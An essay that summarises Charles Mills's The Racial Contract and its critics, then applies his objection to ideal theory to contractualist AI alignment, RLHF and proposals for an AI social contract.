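# Charles Mills's The Racial Contract and the question of whom AI alignment serves

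## What Mills argued in The Racial Contract

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence systems act on intended goals and values. The definition leaves open whose goals and values these are. A company that trains a chatbot to avoid harm has to decide what counts as harm, and its customers, its employees and the people its product affects might each decide differently. One family of answers, drawn from political philosophy, is to align AI with principles that everyone affected could agree to. Critics of these answers can draw on the philosopher Charles W. Mills's *The Racial Contract* (1997), which argues that the agreement political philosophers present as universal was in practice an agreement among white people about how to rule and exploit everyone else. The book is about whom philosophers and governments have meant by "everyone", and not about AI.

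### The social contract

Social contract theory applies the idea of a contract to a whole society. In this theory, people begin in a "state of nature", without government, and agree to set up a state. The state's authority rests on their consent, which they gave as free and equal people.

Social contract theory was most prominent between about 1650 and 1800, and its main theorists disagreed about nearly every element. Thomas Hobbes described the state of nature as a war of all against all, which self-interested people would escape by submitting to an absolute ruler. On the usual reading, he thought that morality itself begins with this agreement. John Locke held that a moral law already binds people in the state of nature, where all are free and equal and can own property, so government exists to protect rights it did not create. Immanuel Kant based equality on personhood, the status every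 rational being has. In *The Social Contract*, Jean-Jacques Rousseau described a just agreement that turns people into citizens, while in the *Discourse on Inequality* (1755) he described a deceitful contract that makes the existing gap between rich and poor permanent.

John Rawls revived social contract theory in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His contract is a thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Mills thought it important that Rawls used the contract only to judge societies, whereas Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau had also used it to explain how societies arose. Mills wanted to restore this explanatory use. He took as his model Rousseau's deceitful contract, which describes the origin of an unjust society as an agreement in order to expose and condemn it. His more immediate inspiration was *The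 Sexual Contract* (1988), in which the political theorist Carole Pateman argued that the social contract rests on a hidden agreement among men to rule women.

### The definition, clause by clause

In *Social Contracts of Exploitation*, a reprint of the book's first chapter, Mills begins his definition of the racial contract by calling it a set of "formal or informal agreements or meta-agreements". A meta-agreement sets the limits within which other contracts hold. Because the racial contract fixes whom the social contract covers, it can operate underneath a social contract whose wording is perfectly egalitarian.

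The parties to the contract are the people whom shifting criteria of appearance, ancestry and culture mark as "white". Only they count as full persons, though Mills makes an allowance for gender, since white women's standing originally depended on their relation to white men. On his account, the agreement itself created the white race.

Nonwhites are the objects of the contract, not parties to it. Mills writes that they cannot genuinely consent, though whites may find it "politic to pretend" that they have. In the last chapter of *The Racial Contract*, however, he allows that nonwhites who came to accept their inferior standing were to that extent signatories too. Presumably he means that people can give in to a status, or learn to believe in it, without consenting to it in a way that would justify it.

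In the second chapter of *The Racial Contract*, Mills defines "subpersons" as beings who look human but, because of their race, ancestry or culture, do not count as fully human and so have a different and lesser set of rights. Others may treat them in ways they may not treat persons. Subpersons have a subordinate civil standing within white-ruled societies, and they are also treated as inferior when they deal with those societies as foreigners. The rules that whites observe among themselves apply to subpersons only weakly or not at all. Mills does not deny that nonwhites had some legal protection. Slave codes and colonial laws did forbid some abuses, but forbidding the abuse of a practice presupposes that the ordinary practice is legitimate.

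The details of the contract vary, but its purpose is always to privilege whites as a group over nonwhites as a group, to exploit nonwhites' bodies, land and resources, and to deny them equal opportunities.

Finally, Mills claims that all whites benefit from the contract because of their position, even though some do not sign it. He grants that class and gender divide the benefits unevenly and that some nonwhites are better off than some whites, so his claim about life chances is statistical. That is weaker than the claim that all whites benefit, unless "benefit" means only that each does better than they would have done as a nonwhite person, other things being equal.

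In Mills's account, white people sign the racial contract through their conduct. David Hume had ridiculed Locke's idea that people tacitly consent to a government by staying in the country, since most of them have nowhere else to go. Mills thinks the racial contract escapes this objection because a white person can refuse it without emigrating, by speaking and struggling against it. His examples include John Brown, who died fighting American slavery, and Hugh Thompson, the helicopter pilot who threatened to fire on his fellow soldiers unless they stopped the massacre at My Lai. Such people still benefit from the contract because of their skin colour. Mills thinks whites who go along with it without question have consented, and he holds them responsible for it.

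### What the contract does

Mills divides the racial contract into political, moral and epistemological parts. Politically, the main change in Hobbes or Locke is that everyone goes from natural man to citizen. In Mills's version, the decisive change comes earlier, when Europeans sort humanity into white and nonwhite. The state of nature then becomes a permanent description of nonwhite people and the places where they live, rather than a stage that everyone leaves. In settler states such as Australia and the United States, Europeans saw the inhabitants as "savages" in a wilderness, with no society to lose. In the colonies of Asia and Africa, they conceded that societies existed but called them stagnant or corrupt and treated the inhabitants as wards. The resulting state has the task of maintaining the racial order, among others, so it is not neutral.

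Morally, the contract grants only whites the natural freedom and equality that Locke ascribed to all men. Mills calls the result "Herrenvolk ethics", after the German for "master race", and argues that any moral theory can take this form. A Herrenvolk Kantian respects persons but does not regard nonwhites as persons, and a Herrenvolk utilitarian adds up everyone's welfare but counts each nonwhite person as less than one. For nonwhites, the choice of theory matters less than whether they count under it. Mills does not discuss machines, but by the same reasoning, choosing between Kantian and utilitarian principles for an AI system settles little until someone decides whom those principles protect.

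The epistemological part of the contract concerns what people have to believe. Mills thinks contract theorists presuppose an agreement about knowledge, though they do not usually speak of one. Locke's people can all discern right and wrong by reason, and whoever does so counts as a competent knower. In a racial state the official picture of the world is false, so full members have to get things wrong in approved ways. Mills calls this an "epistemology of ignorance", and in later work "white ignorance". The pattern of misperception is useful to those who share it, but it leaves whites "unable to understand the world they themselves have made". Institutions reinforced this pattern. American slaves could not testify against their masters, nor Australian Aborigines against settlers, and European writers credited the art of Benin to the Portuguese and the buildings of Zimbabwe to Arabs. Mills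 argues that nonwhites, who have no stake in the false picture, tend to see through it, at least until others condition them to accept it.

The danger of this idea is that it can count disagreement as evidence in its favour. Mills does this toward the end of the book, when he writes that those who claim not to recognise his picture are continuing the epistemology of ignorance. The idea is easier to defend where one can point to particular evidence, such as the excluded testimony, that people had but refused to hear.

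All three parts serve an economic end, which is why Mills calls the racial contract an "exploitation contract". Hobbes and Locke also thought that people found states partly to protect what they produce and own, but this is secondary in their theories. For Mills, material advantage is the purpose of the moral ranking. He distinguishes an expropriation contract, by which Europeans took land; a slavery contract, by which they took labour; and a colonial contract, by which they ruled Asia, Africa and the Pacific. He cites the sociologists Melvin Oliver and Thomas Shapiro as evidence that the gains persist. They report that in the United States in 1988, black households earned 62 cents for every dollar that white households earned. The gap in median net worth was far wider, at $3,700 against $43,800, because families hand wealth down.

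Mills argues that a long series of historical acts together amount to a racial contract, "not just metaphorically but close to literally", though he does not claim that anyone signed a document by that name. These acts include a treaty of 1494, signed at Tordesillas, in which Spain and Portugal split the world between them; a debate at Valladolid in 1550–51 over whether Native Americans were really human; and the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, at which European powers partitioned Africa. He therefore considers the racial contract more real than the social contract, which its modern theorists themselves treat as hypothetical, and easier to date than Pateman's sexual contract, which began in antiquity.

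### An example: the Requerimiento

Before taking land in the Americas, Spanish conquerors read its inhabitants a long statement, the *Requerimiento*, in a language the inhabitants did not understand. According to the text, Christ had entrusted the land to the pope, and through him to the kings of Spain. Under its terms, Indians who accepted Spanish rule would not be enslaved, and Spain could lawfully make war on those who did not accept it.

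The parties to this agreement were the Church and the Crown, who had settled the question of sovereignty before anyone read the statement out. The people it was read to were the objects of the agreement and had no part in making it. Politically, the statement turned peoples with their own rulers into subjects or enemies, although Pope Innocent IV had conceded in the thirteenth century that non-Christians had a natural right to choose their secular leaders. Morally, it kept the rule that a war needs a just cause but applied it in a way the other side could not satisfy. Epistemologically, it relied on the pretence that the hearers had understood an offer and refused it, and on the assumption that rejecting Christianity proved a person irrational. Economically, it led to dispossession and forced labour. Bartolomé de Las Casas, the friar who chronicled the conquest, said of the statement that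 one did not know whether to laugh or cry.

The *Requerimiento* fits Mills's argument imperfectly, because it divides Christians from heathens, and a heathen could cross the line by converting. Mills answers that race gradually replaced religion as the marker, and that this helped the conquerors because nobody can convert out of a race. By 1857 the line was openly racial. In the *Dred Scott* case, Chief Justice Roger Taney described a long-settled opinion that black people had "no rights which the white man was bound to respect".

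### Three claims and the evidence for each

Mills makes three claims in *The Racial Contract* that are easy to confuse but need separate proof: that the classic authors held racist views, that they meant their theories to cover only whites, and that Europeans built the modern world on those terms.

Mills can easily show that Kant held racist views from Kant's own writings, which ranked Europeans, Asians, Africans and Native Americans by innate talent and once cited a man's black skin as proof that what the man said was stupid. The evidence about Locke is mainly his conduct, since he invested in the slave-trading Royal Africa Company and helped write a constitution for Carolina that provided for slavery.

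It is much harder to establish that these men meant their theories for whites only, since a bigot can state a principle that covers everybody and then fail to live by it. The evidence has to connect the racial opinion with the terms of the theory. *The Racial Contract* offers such a connection for each author, though some are weaker than others. Hobbes's one real-life example of people in a state of nature is "the savage people in many places of America", from which Mills infers that the condition is literal for nonwhites and hypothetical for whites. But Mills also concedes that Hobbes was enough of a racial egalitarian to think that Europeans could sink into it too. Rousseau claimed that the savages of America had neither metallurgy nor agriculture, two centuries after Europeans met the Aztecs and Incas. This gross error places Native Americans low on his scale, but it does not by itself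 exclude them from the just contract. Locke condemned hereditary slavery while profiting from the slave trade. Mills suggests that the inconsistency would disappear if Locke thought Africans less than fully human, but nothing in Mills's discussion rules out that Locke was a hypocrite, or that he preferred not to think about where the money came from.

Kant is the best case, because he had a worked-out theory of race and taught anthropology and physical geography for forty years. Mills relies on the philosopher Emmanuel Eze, who reads Kant's ethics together with these lectures and concludes that Kant reserved full humanity for white Europeans. The conclusion depends on reading the two together, because the ethics alone treats a person as a rational being, with no apparent restriction by race.

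Mills is strongest on his claim about the modern world, which rests on laws, treaties, court judgments and records of who ended up owning what. The claim does not depend on what any philosopher intended. The American judge Joseph Story, for instance, explained that discovery gave Europeans dominion over American land and left the Indians "a mere right of occupancy". This was the law regardless of what Locke had meant by "all men". By 1914 Europe held about 85 per cent of the earth as colonies, dominions and dependencies.

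Two extensions of the historical claim need more evidence. The first is that colonial plunder made Europe rich. This is a question for economic historians, and Mills reports that even those who agree with him differ over how much plunder contributed. The second is that white supremacy has outlived its legal abolition. In this "de facto" phase, the law counts everyone as a person but takes the existing distribution of property and opportunity as its starting point. Only current figures on wealth, housing and work can support this claim, and Mills's are now some thirty years old. An argument that applies Mills to AI needs some version of this second claim, but it doesn't need the one about the philosophers' intentions.

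### The domination contract and the quarrel with Pateman

The 1997 book describes an exploitation contract, and "domination contract" is not its central term. Stephen Ferguson (2008), in *Contractarianism as Method*, quotes Mills using the phrase "group domination contract" in 2000, but Mills developed the concept in *Contract and Domination* (2007), which he wrote with Pateman. A domination contract is any contract by which one group rules another, whether by race, sex or class. Examples include the racial contract, the sexual contract and Rousseau's deceitful contract between rich and poor.

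Pateman and Mills disagreed about whether contract theory was worth saving. The political scientist Fred Lee, in *What can social contracts do*, reconstructs the dispute from their two best-known books. Pateman starts from actual contracts, above all employment and marriage. An employer supposedly buys labour and not the worker, but labour cannot be separated from the worker, so the employer acquires authority over that person. The marriage contract likewise gave a husband authority over a wife who had "freely" agreed to it. In both cases people use their freedom to place themselves under someone else's command, and the contract makes their subordination look like choice. Pateman concludes that contract routinely generates domination, and that free and equal relations must take some other form.

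In a note to *The Racial Contract*, Mills argues that domination within contract theory is contingent. European imperialism produced the racial contract, and nothing in the idea of agreement required it. He also argues that the dominant group did not have to be white, citing imperial Japan's plans for a world led by the "Yamato race". He uses "contract" as a metaphor for arrangements that people made and could remake, and he later proposed reworking Rawls's version to address racial and sexual injustice.

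Lee points out that the racial and sexual contracts subordinate people differently. The racial contract excludes nonwhites whether or not they agree, while the sexual contract includes women and depends on their agreement, which makes their subordination look like freedom. If this is right, Mills's defence of contract theory does not answer Pateman's worry, because extending the contract remedies exclusion but does little for people whom the contract subordinated by including them.

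### Objections from Garcia and Ferguson

In "The Racial Contract Hypothesis" (2001), the philosopher J. L. A. Garcia took Mills to be hypothesizing that a racial contract historically existed. Ferguson reads the book the same way, and there is support for this in the text, since Mills says that the racial contract has the "best claim to being an actual historical fact". This reading creates a difficulty for the theory, because Mills would have to show that there was an agreement. Papal bulls, treaties and court rulings spread over several centuries, made by people who mostly never met, are not obviously one agreement.

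Mills replied in 2002 that the racial contract is a methodology and not a hypothesis. The introduction to *The Racial Contract* had already drawn this distinction by separating three claims: that white supremacy exists and has existed for many years, that it is a political system, and that one can "illuminatingly" theorise it as resting on a contract among whites. Only the contract is a method, and one judges a method by what it helps to explain. The reply therefore succeeds for the contract, but the existence of white supremacy remains a factual claim that needs evidence like any other. If the agreement is a device for understanding a system, so is talk of "signing" it, and the blame that Mills attaches to signatories needs some independent ground in what particular people knew and did.

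Ferguson's own objection is Marxist. He argues that Mills promises to criticize contract theory from outside but criticizes it from inside, exposing the contract theorists' racism while keeping their liberalism and, with it, capitalism. Mills had said as much in *The Racial Contract*, where he wrote that white contractarians had betrayed ideals that were not necessarily at fault. Ferguson thinks Mills's mistake was to keep those ideals. Mills and Rawls both ask how a society should distribute wealth and opportunity, but Marxists hold that the distribution follows from who owns the means of production. Removing race from capitalism would therefore still leave poor whites poor. Ferguson also denies that race could be removed, because he thinks racism has its material basis in capitalist production, and he cites the slave trade as evidence. He quotes Mills accepting a future of non-racist capitalism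 with "huge class differences", and asks why someone who believes that people can overcome racial interests should regard class interests as fixed.

The best answer open to Mills starts from a historical point in his notes. White workers as a group did not join nonwhites in opposing slavery, colonialism or segregation, and anyone who treats class as fundamental has to explain why. Mills can explain it because he holds that racial exploitation benefits whites of every class. He can add that racial exploitation already violates liberal principles once they cover everyone, so its opponents don't have to convert anyone to socialism first. The demand is not timid, either. Mills asked his critics to imagine alien arbitrators rearranging the planet's economy to make reparation for its racial injustices, and asked whether that would not count as revolutionary.

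None of this proves that racism could disappear while capitalism remained, but Ferguson has not proved that it couldn't. The fact that capitalists profited from slavery explains a good deal about where modern racism came from, but not whether capitalism still depends on racism.

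## Alignment by hypothetical agreement and Mills's objection to ideal theory

Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under specified fair conditions, regardless of what they have actually agreed to. In contractualist alignment, developers work out which principles the people affected by an AI system would accept under those conditions, then train or instruct the system to follow them.

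In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) argues for this approach. He doubts that any existing moral theory is completely true, since each has strongly counterintuitive implications or leaves too much open. Even a developer who had found the true theory could not expect to persuade everyone, because reasonable people disagree about values and argument does not always resolve their disagreements. Building the theory into a powerful technology would therefore impose it on people who reject it, which Gabriel thinks could lead to domination. He concludes that developers should look for fair principles rather than "true" ones.

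One way to find principles for aligning AI is Rawls's veil of ignorance. Gabriel thinks that people behind the veil, who do not know their own place in society, would probably want AI to be safe and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he suggests that they would want opportunities for human control and would oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. A strong version of this last principle would require AI to benefit the world's worst-off people to count as aligned.

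### From thought experiment to bargaining machine

Nobody can observe a hypothetical choice, but experimenters can hide information from real people and see what they choose. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) did this in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, which reports five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant played a tree-harvesting game with three bots, though only one study told participants that the other players were bots. The four positions in the game ranged from severely disadvantaged to very productive. Participants chose whether an AI assistant would follow a rule of helping the most disadvantaged players or of maximizing the harvest by helping those already in the best positions. Some participants chose before learning their own position, and others chose after.

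In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged were 9.3 times as high behind the veil. In the next three they were between 2.2 and 4.5 times as high. The researchers found no significant effect in the fifth study, where they replaced the descriptions of the rules with "Principle A" and "Principle B". The wording of those descriptions may explain part of the earlier results, though a null result from 235 people is weak evidence that the veil had no effect.

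The researchers then moved participants to new positions and asked whether they would choose the same rule again. In the second study, some of those who had chosen to help the disadvantaged now stood to lose by it. Among them, 66 per cent of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their position. This is some evidence that people who choose without knowing their interests stand by the choice once they learn them.

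In PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), the researchers pointed out that they had tested one kind of scenario and that the results might vary across regions and cultures. The experimenters also assigned the bad positions in the game at random. No one had taken the disadvantaged players' trees, so participants had no past wrong to consider, and neither rule could have repaired one.

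Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) present a more recent version of contractualist alignment in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, which Gabriel co-authored. Real negotiation among everyone affected is slow and expensive, so they propose that an AI system approximate its outcome and use effort only where it is worthwhile. The method that takes the most resources is actual bargaining between people, for instance in a citizens' assembly. The system can use fewer resources by simulating a negotiation between the parties, or by working out what would happen if everybody followed a proposed rule. The method that takes the least is applying a ready-made rule that stands in for earlier agreements.

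Levine and colleagues offer one way to make this precise. They measure the mutual benefit of an arrangement by multiplying together each person's gain in utility (Δu), a method that comes from the mathematician John Nash. Each gain counts from a "non-cooperative baseline", meaning what the person would have without the arrangement. Because the gains multiply, an arrangement that gives one person nothing scores zero, however much the others gain. The system then picks the method *m* that maximises the expected benefit minus the cost *C* of using that method:

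E[Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δu_N − C(m)]

The researchers tested the idea on four language models, using 240 cases that an AI agent might meet, such as whether it may open a colleague's protected file when it cannot reach the colleague. The usual rule gives the right answer in the 120 easy cases, but in the 120 hard cases everyone involved would gain if the agent broke it. Models told to follow rules used little computation but did poorly on the hard cases. Models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly perfect but used the most computation. Models told to choose a method first were highly accurate and used a moderate amount of computation. However, the researchers wrote the answer key themselves and assumed that the right answer in a hard case is the one a simulated bargain would reach. The experiment shows that models can carry out the method, but it does not test whether the people affected would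 accept the results.

### Mills's objection and its arrival in AI ethics

Mills set out his objection to this style of reasoning in "'Ideal Theory' as Ideology" (2005). Ideal theory works out what justice requires by starting from an idealised society. Mills accepts that every theory simplifies, but he objects to "idealization to the exclusion, or at least marginalization, of the actual" (quoted in Estrada 2020, *Ideal theory in AI ethics*). Theorists who leave out domination and exploitation omit much of what makes real societies unjust. Mills calls the habit ideology because it suits privileged people, whose lives come closest to the ideal and who therefore notice the mismatch least.

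The objection entered AI ethics in 2020, the year of Gabriel's article, when *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020) directed it at fairness metrics, which measure how far an algorithm's decisions depart from some kind of parity between groups. Researchers describe a fair world, measure the distance from it, and adjust the algorithm to reduce that distance. Fazelpour and Lipton call this small-scale ideal theory, and they object that the same measurement can have different causes. In American higher education, a simple parity metric counts both the gap between white and East Asian students and the gap between white and black students as violations. But discrimination produced the gap between white and black students, while the gap that appears to favour Asian students arose despite discrimination. An admissions office therefore cannot decide how to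 respond from the size of the gaps alone.

They also describe a test on admissions to a graduate computer science programme, in which an algorithm had to admit men and women at equal rates without using gender. It did so by favouring applicants in subfields that women already tended to choose. Women in the most male-dominated subfields lost out, although those subfields most needed them.

Fazelpour and Lipton argue mainly from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson and cite Mills in passing. Estrada argues directly from Mills's 2005 essay and does not cite *The Racial Contract*. He tries to explain why AI ethics had flourished as an academic field but done so little to change the industry. Part of his answer is that scholars from different disciplines can easily agree that fairness is good, but not on what it requires in a particular case. He also argues that abstraction lets them avoid conflict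 with the companies that help fund them. This explanation is plausible, but Estrada supports it with observations about his field rather than systematic evidence.

### The argument against contractualist alignment

Mills's essay is not about AI, and Fazelpour, Lipton and Estrada do not discuss contractualist alignment. Applied to it, the objection becomes an argument with three premises:

1. Someone has to specify who the parties are and which conditions count as fair.
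2. People who made such specifications have excluded others while claiming to speak for everyone.
3. Leaving history out of the specification hides what some people owe to others.

Therefore a hypothetical agreement can carry an existing injustice into an AI system and make it look fair.

Someone has to specify the terms of a hypothetical agreement. Weidinger and colleagues chose the two rules, the four positions and the facts to hide. Zhi-Xuan and Carroll (2024) want "all relevant stakeholders" to negotiate the standards for each role that an AI system plays, so somebody must decide who is relevant. These decisions would matter less if every fair procedure led to the same principles, but Cunningham, Krier and colleagues (2025) dispute the assumption that rational people would converge on a single ethics under ideal conditions. If they are right, a different specification may produce a different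 agreement. Voting has the same weakness as contractualism, since a developer who holds a vote has to decide who votes and on what.

*The Racial Contract* is about the history of exclusion. In his 2020 lecture *Theorizing Racial Justice*, Mills adds that liberalism as practised excluded most of the world's population from equal consideration, so that exclusion was the norm and not an anomaly. The evidence about AI is thinner. Gabriel reports a review of 84 sets of AI ethics principles, which found that corporations and private industry had produced the largest share and that Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were under-represented. This shows a gap in who wrote the principles, but not that the writers denied anyone equal standing, and a veil of ignorance is supposed to cover everybody. The history of exclusion therefore gives people reason to check a claim of universality,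 but it cannot show that a particular claim is false.

To illustrate the premise about history, suppose an AI system has $1,000 of aid to divide between Ana and Ben, who each own $2,000 and have the same needs. Ben is poor because of bad harvests, and Ana because a former government seized her grandparents' land for white settlers. Everyone accepts that she would otherwise own $2,600. A rule that favours the worst-off gives them $500 each, because they are equally badly off. A corrective rule first restores the missing $600 to Ana and then splits the remaining $400 equally, so Ana receives $800 and Ben $200.

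The formula from Levine and colleagues can yield either division, depending on the baseline. Let *x* be Ana's share, and count each dollar as one unit of utility. If we measure Ana's and Ben's gains from what they own now, the product of the gains is *x*(1,000 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is 500. If we measure from what they would have owned without the seizure, the product is (*x* − 600)(1,000 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is 800. A non-cooperative baseline is naturally the first, since it is what Ana and Ben have if they make no deal. Levine and colleagues require that the agreement be free of coercion and deception, but they do not state the same requirement for how people acquired the property they bring to it.

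So the premise holds for rules that look only at present holdings. But the corrective rule also has a problem, because it gives Ben $300 less than the equal split would, even though he took nothing from Ana. The government owes the debt, or perhaps whoever now has the land does, and it is strange to collect it from a fund for poor people. Splitting the aid equally may well be right, as long as nobody treats that as settling Ana's claim.

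### Can Rawls's veil deal with racism?

A defender of the veil can answer that it already hides race. People who do not know their own race will not choose a racist society, because they might belong to a race it harms. Mills agrees. He thinks the veil justifies rules against discrimination in an ideal society, but that such rules do not correct the effects of past discrimination in an actual one. In the example, the veil prevents Ana from getting less than Ben because of her race, but it leaves the $600 where it is. Rawls counted compensation among the "pressing and urgent" problems, but he never worked out principles for it.

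The philosopher Tommie Shelby thought that Rawls's existing principles could remedy much racial injustice. In a 2004 article and a 2013 reply to Mills, he drew on Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity, which bars discrimination and also requires that people with the same talent and ambition have the same prospects, whatever class they were born into. Much of the damage from past racism now reaches black Americans through the poverty of their families and neighbourhoods, so meeting this standard would remove a great deal of it. Mills objected that Rawls designed the principle for a society without that history. The United States has never come close to fair equality of opportunity, and achieving it would change more lives than most programmes of reparation. But Mills also has a point, because a claim based on theft, unlike one based on poverty, remains after the poverty ends.

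By 2020 Mills had come to believe that all such attempts were misguided from the start. In his last book, *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls had written that a democratic society excludes "a caste, slave, or a racist one". Mills took this to mean that Rawls's theory does not apply to racist societies, and therefore not to the United States. When Mills presented the idea at Harvard, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, a friend of Rawls, told him that Rawls had thought of the United States as a racist society. Mills answered that Rawls had described the segregated country of 1945 as a liberal democratic people.

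A simpler reading is that Rawls was describing the society his principles aim at, and left open how to apply them to other societies. Mills replies that Rawls's theory would then also apply to slave societies and theocracies, which he considers absurd. This is not obviously absurd, since a principle can guide the reform of a society that falls far short of it. The argument against contractualist alignment depends only on the question Shelby and Mills were debating, whether a fair distribution also settles past wrongs, and not on Mills's new reading.

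### Does case-by-case feedback avoid the problem?

Developers train many AI systems with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters compare answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Pattison (2025), in *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*, argues that RLHF is not ideal theory, because raters can judge which of two answers is better or less harmful without picturing a perfectly just world, and because developers correct failures as they find them. Pattison thinks that fairness metrics deserved the criticism of ideal theory but that RLHF does not.

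This argument works under his definition of ideal theorists as people who describe perfect justice before they try to improve anything. But he explicitly sets aside Mills's complaint about idealisation, which does apply to RLHF. A rater who reads that Ana and Ben each own $2,000, and then compares two ways of dividing the aid, will probably prefer the equal split. The rater overlooks the seizure because the prompt omitted it, not because of a theory of justice.

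Someone also has to decide what the raters' judgements are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible roles for raters: extending the designers' own judgement, supplying independent evidence about some fact, or exercising authority of their own. Raters who extend the designers' judgement are still applying the designers' values. If raters have their own authority, the developer has to explain why these people have it and others do not.

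### Mills's own version of the contract

Unlike Pateman, Mills wanted to keep the contract. In his version of the thought experiment, people again choose principles out of self-interest from behind a veil, but they know that one race has historically dominated the others in their society. They do not know which race they belong to or how large each group is. If they knew that only one person in ten belonged to the subordinate race, they might gamble on being among the other nine. Because they don't know, they have to guard against both belonging to the subordinate race in a society that has barely changed and belonging to the dominant race when the others take revenge.

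Mills thinks they would choose to end racially unequal citizenship, racial exploitation and racial disrespect. Unlike Rawls, who ranks his principles by priority, Mills gives these three equal weight. He also drops Rawls's requirement that inequalities benefit the least advantaged. He argues that racial justice means closing the gap between the races, and that Rawls's requirement is irrelevant to race because no modern Western liberal society has ever put it into practice. He expects the objection that nobody could disagree with his principles, and replies that people will disagree once they see what follows from them. Ending exploitation, for example, would require measures to make up for the wealth that whites gained through discrimination in jobs and mortgages.

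Mills did not apply this to AI, but researchers could do so with a small change to Weidinger and colleagues' harvesting game. They could tell participants that the players with the best fields had taken trees from the players with the worst, and let participants choose a rule under which the AI assistant returns the trees. If participants behind the veil still preferred to help the most disadvantaged, that would suggest people care more about need than about repair. If they chose to return the trees, principles drawn from the original game would leave out something people want.

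Mills's version is difficult to apply because someone has to supply the history. Ana's $600 loss was stipulated, but in real cases people dispute both what happened and how much was lost. Claims also differ in kind. Mills notes that Native Americans seek land and sovereignty, while African Americans seek affirmative action or reparations. He hopes that his principles are abstract enough to cover both, but principles that abstract cannot determine how much anyone is owed. Whoever writes the history that the choosers receive has much the same power as whoever specifies the parties, and Mills's account of white ignorance gives reason to expect official histories to leave things out. The actual people with claims, rather than hypothetical parties, would have to help write the history.

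## Consent and calls for an AI social contract

People who call for an AI social contract may mean a public agreement on the trade-offs that algorithms must respect, a new economic settlement between companies, states and citizens, or a standard for judging whether AI governance is legitimate. Actual people must negotiate a public agreement or an economic settlement, unlike the hypothetical agreements of contractualist alignment, so Mills's question about who counts as a party applies directly.

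### Rahwan's algorithmic social contract

In *Society-in-the-Loop*, the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan (2017) starts from systems with a "human in the loop", such as an autopilot supervised by a pilot who can correct its mistakes and is accountable for what it does. This works because everyone on board wants the plane to land safely. The people affected by an algorithm that steers millions of cars, or selects the news for millions of readers, have no such agreed goal. Rahwan thinks society must decide how to trade values such as security and privacy against each other, and who gets the benefits and who bears the burdens. He calls the result an "algorithmic social contract". Engineers would build its terms into the system, and others would check that the system complies. To find out what terms people want, Rahwan and his colleagues ran a public survey on how driverless cars should act in moral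 dilemmas, and collected over 30 million decisions.

Rahwan recognizes that algorithms can reinforce inequality, for instance in policing, but his short history of social contract theory runs from Hobbes to Rawls and later theorists without mentioning Mills. His example of passengers and pedestrians can show what Mills would add. Suppose a city has to choose between two settings for driverless cars. Under setting A, 4 passengers and 10 pedestrians die each year, and under setting B, 10 passengers and 2 pedestrians die. B is better because 12 people die instead of 14. But if the negotiators count a pedestrian's death as half a passenger's, A counts as 9 deaths and B as 11, so they choose A. If the passengers are mostly white and the pedestrians mostly black, this is close to what Mills called Herrenvolk utilitarianism, and everyone at the negotiation may have agreed to it.

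### Altman's remark and a reply from India

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, spoke by video to the AI for Good summit in Geneva on 30 May 2024. His interviewer, Nicholas Thompson, asked whether AI would make incomes more or less equal. According to Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024), Altman answered that AI would help the poorest people more than the richest, but over a long period he expected that "there will be some change required to the social contract" because the technology would be so powerful. When Thompson asked whether AI companies would lead the change, Altman said society would decide instead, as it had with social safety nets. He thought designing a new contract all at once would be "really bad".

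Thompson also reminded Altman that, in an interview eight years earlier, he had described a plan to let much of the world elect representatives to a board governing OpenAI. Altman said he still favoured something like it but declined to give details.

Soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the legal scholars Vijay Tiwari and Kaif Siddiqui replied in The Wire, an Indian news site, to the remark about the social contract. Drawing directly on Mills and Pateman, they argue that social contract theory came from Europe and left out most of humanity, and that colonial rule then spread it as universal truth. A contract that technology companies write may exclude the same people again, so Tiwari and Siddiqui want marginalised people to examine any proposal for a new one. They point to the technology billionaires at Donald Trump's second inauguration, Elon Musk's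 support for a far-right party in Germany, and Meta's decision to end its fact-checking.

Tiwari and Siddiqui extend the argument beyond white rule. The historian Gyanendra Pandey observed that a dominant group treats itself as the norm and everyone else as "different". In India, caste Hindus are treated as the norm, and Muslims, tribal peoples and Dalits (the castes once called untouchable) as different. Tiwari and Siddiqui call caste a form of internal colonialism and predict that an Indian-made AI will carry caste Hindu biases for as long as caste lasts. They also note that the online version of DeepSeek's model must follow Chinese censorship rules, although anyone can modify the open version.

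Mills's theory can be extended to caste, because his domination contract is not limited to white rule. A caste contract would also complicate the account in *The Racial Contract*, because an upper-caste Indian would be an object of the global racial contract but a party to the local caste contract.

Tiwari and Siddiqui leave much unproved. Altman had proposed no terms and had denied that companies would lead, so there was no draft contract to criticise. The political alliances of billionaires give a reason for suspicion, but they don't show whom a future agreement would exclude. The prediction about caste is plausible, but Tiwari and Siddiqui didn't test it on an Indian model. Researchers could do so by giving a model pairs of requests that differ only in whether a surname suggests a Dalit or a Brahmin. Chinese censorship restricts what users of every group can learn, so it is not by itself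 an example of what Mills described. Tiwari and Siddiqui also confuse two philosophers when they attribute to "Mills" the view that backward nations, women and children have no right to liberty. They presumably mean John Stuart Mill, who did exclude children and "backward states of society" in *On Liberty* but argued for women's equality.

The argument applies better to the proposals OpenAI published in April 2026 for the transition to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Gardels quotes them at length in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. OpenAI's model is the New Deal, the American reforms of the 1930s, which it says helped modernise the social contract through labour protections and safety nets. Its main economic proposal is a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and in firms using AI, and could pay the returns to "every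 citizen". OpenAI wants people everywhere to have access to useful AI, but such a fund would share its returns only with citizens of the country that sets it up.

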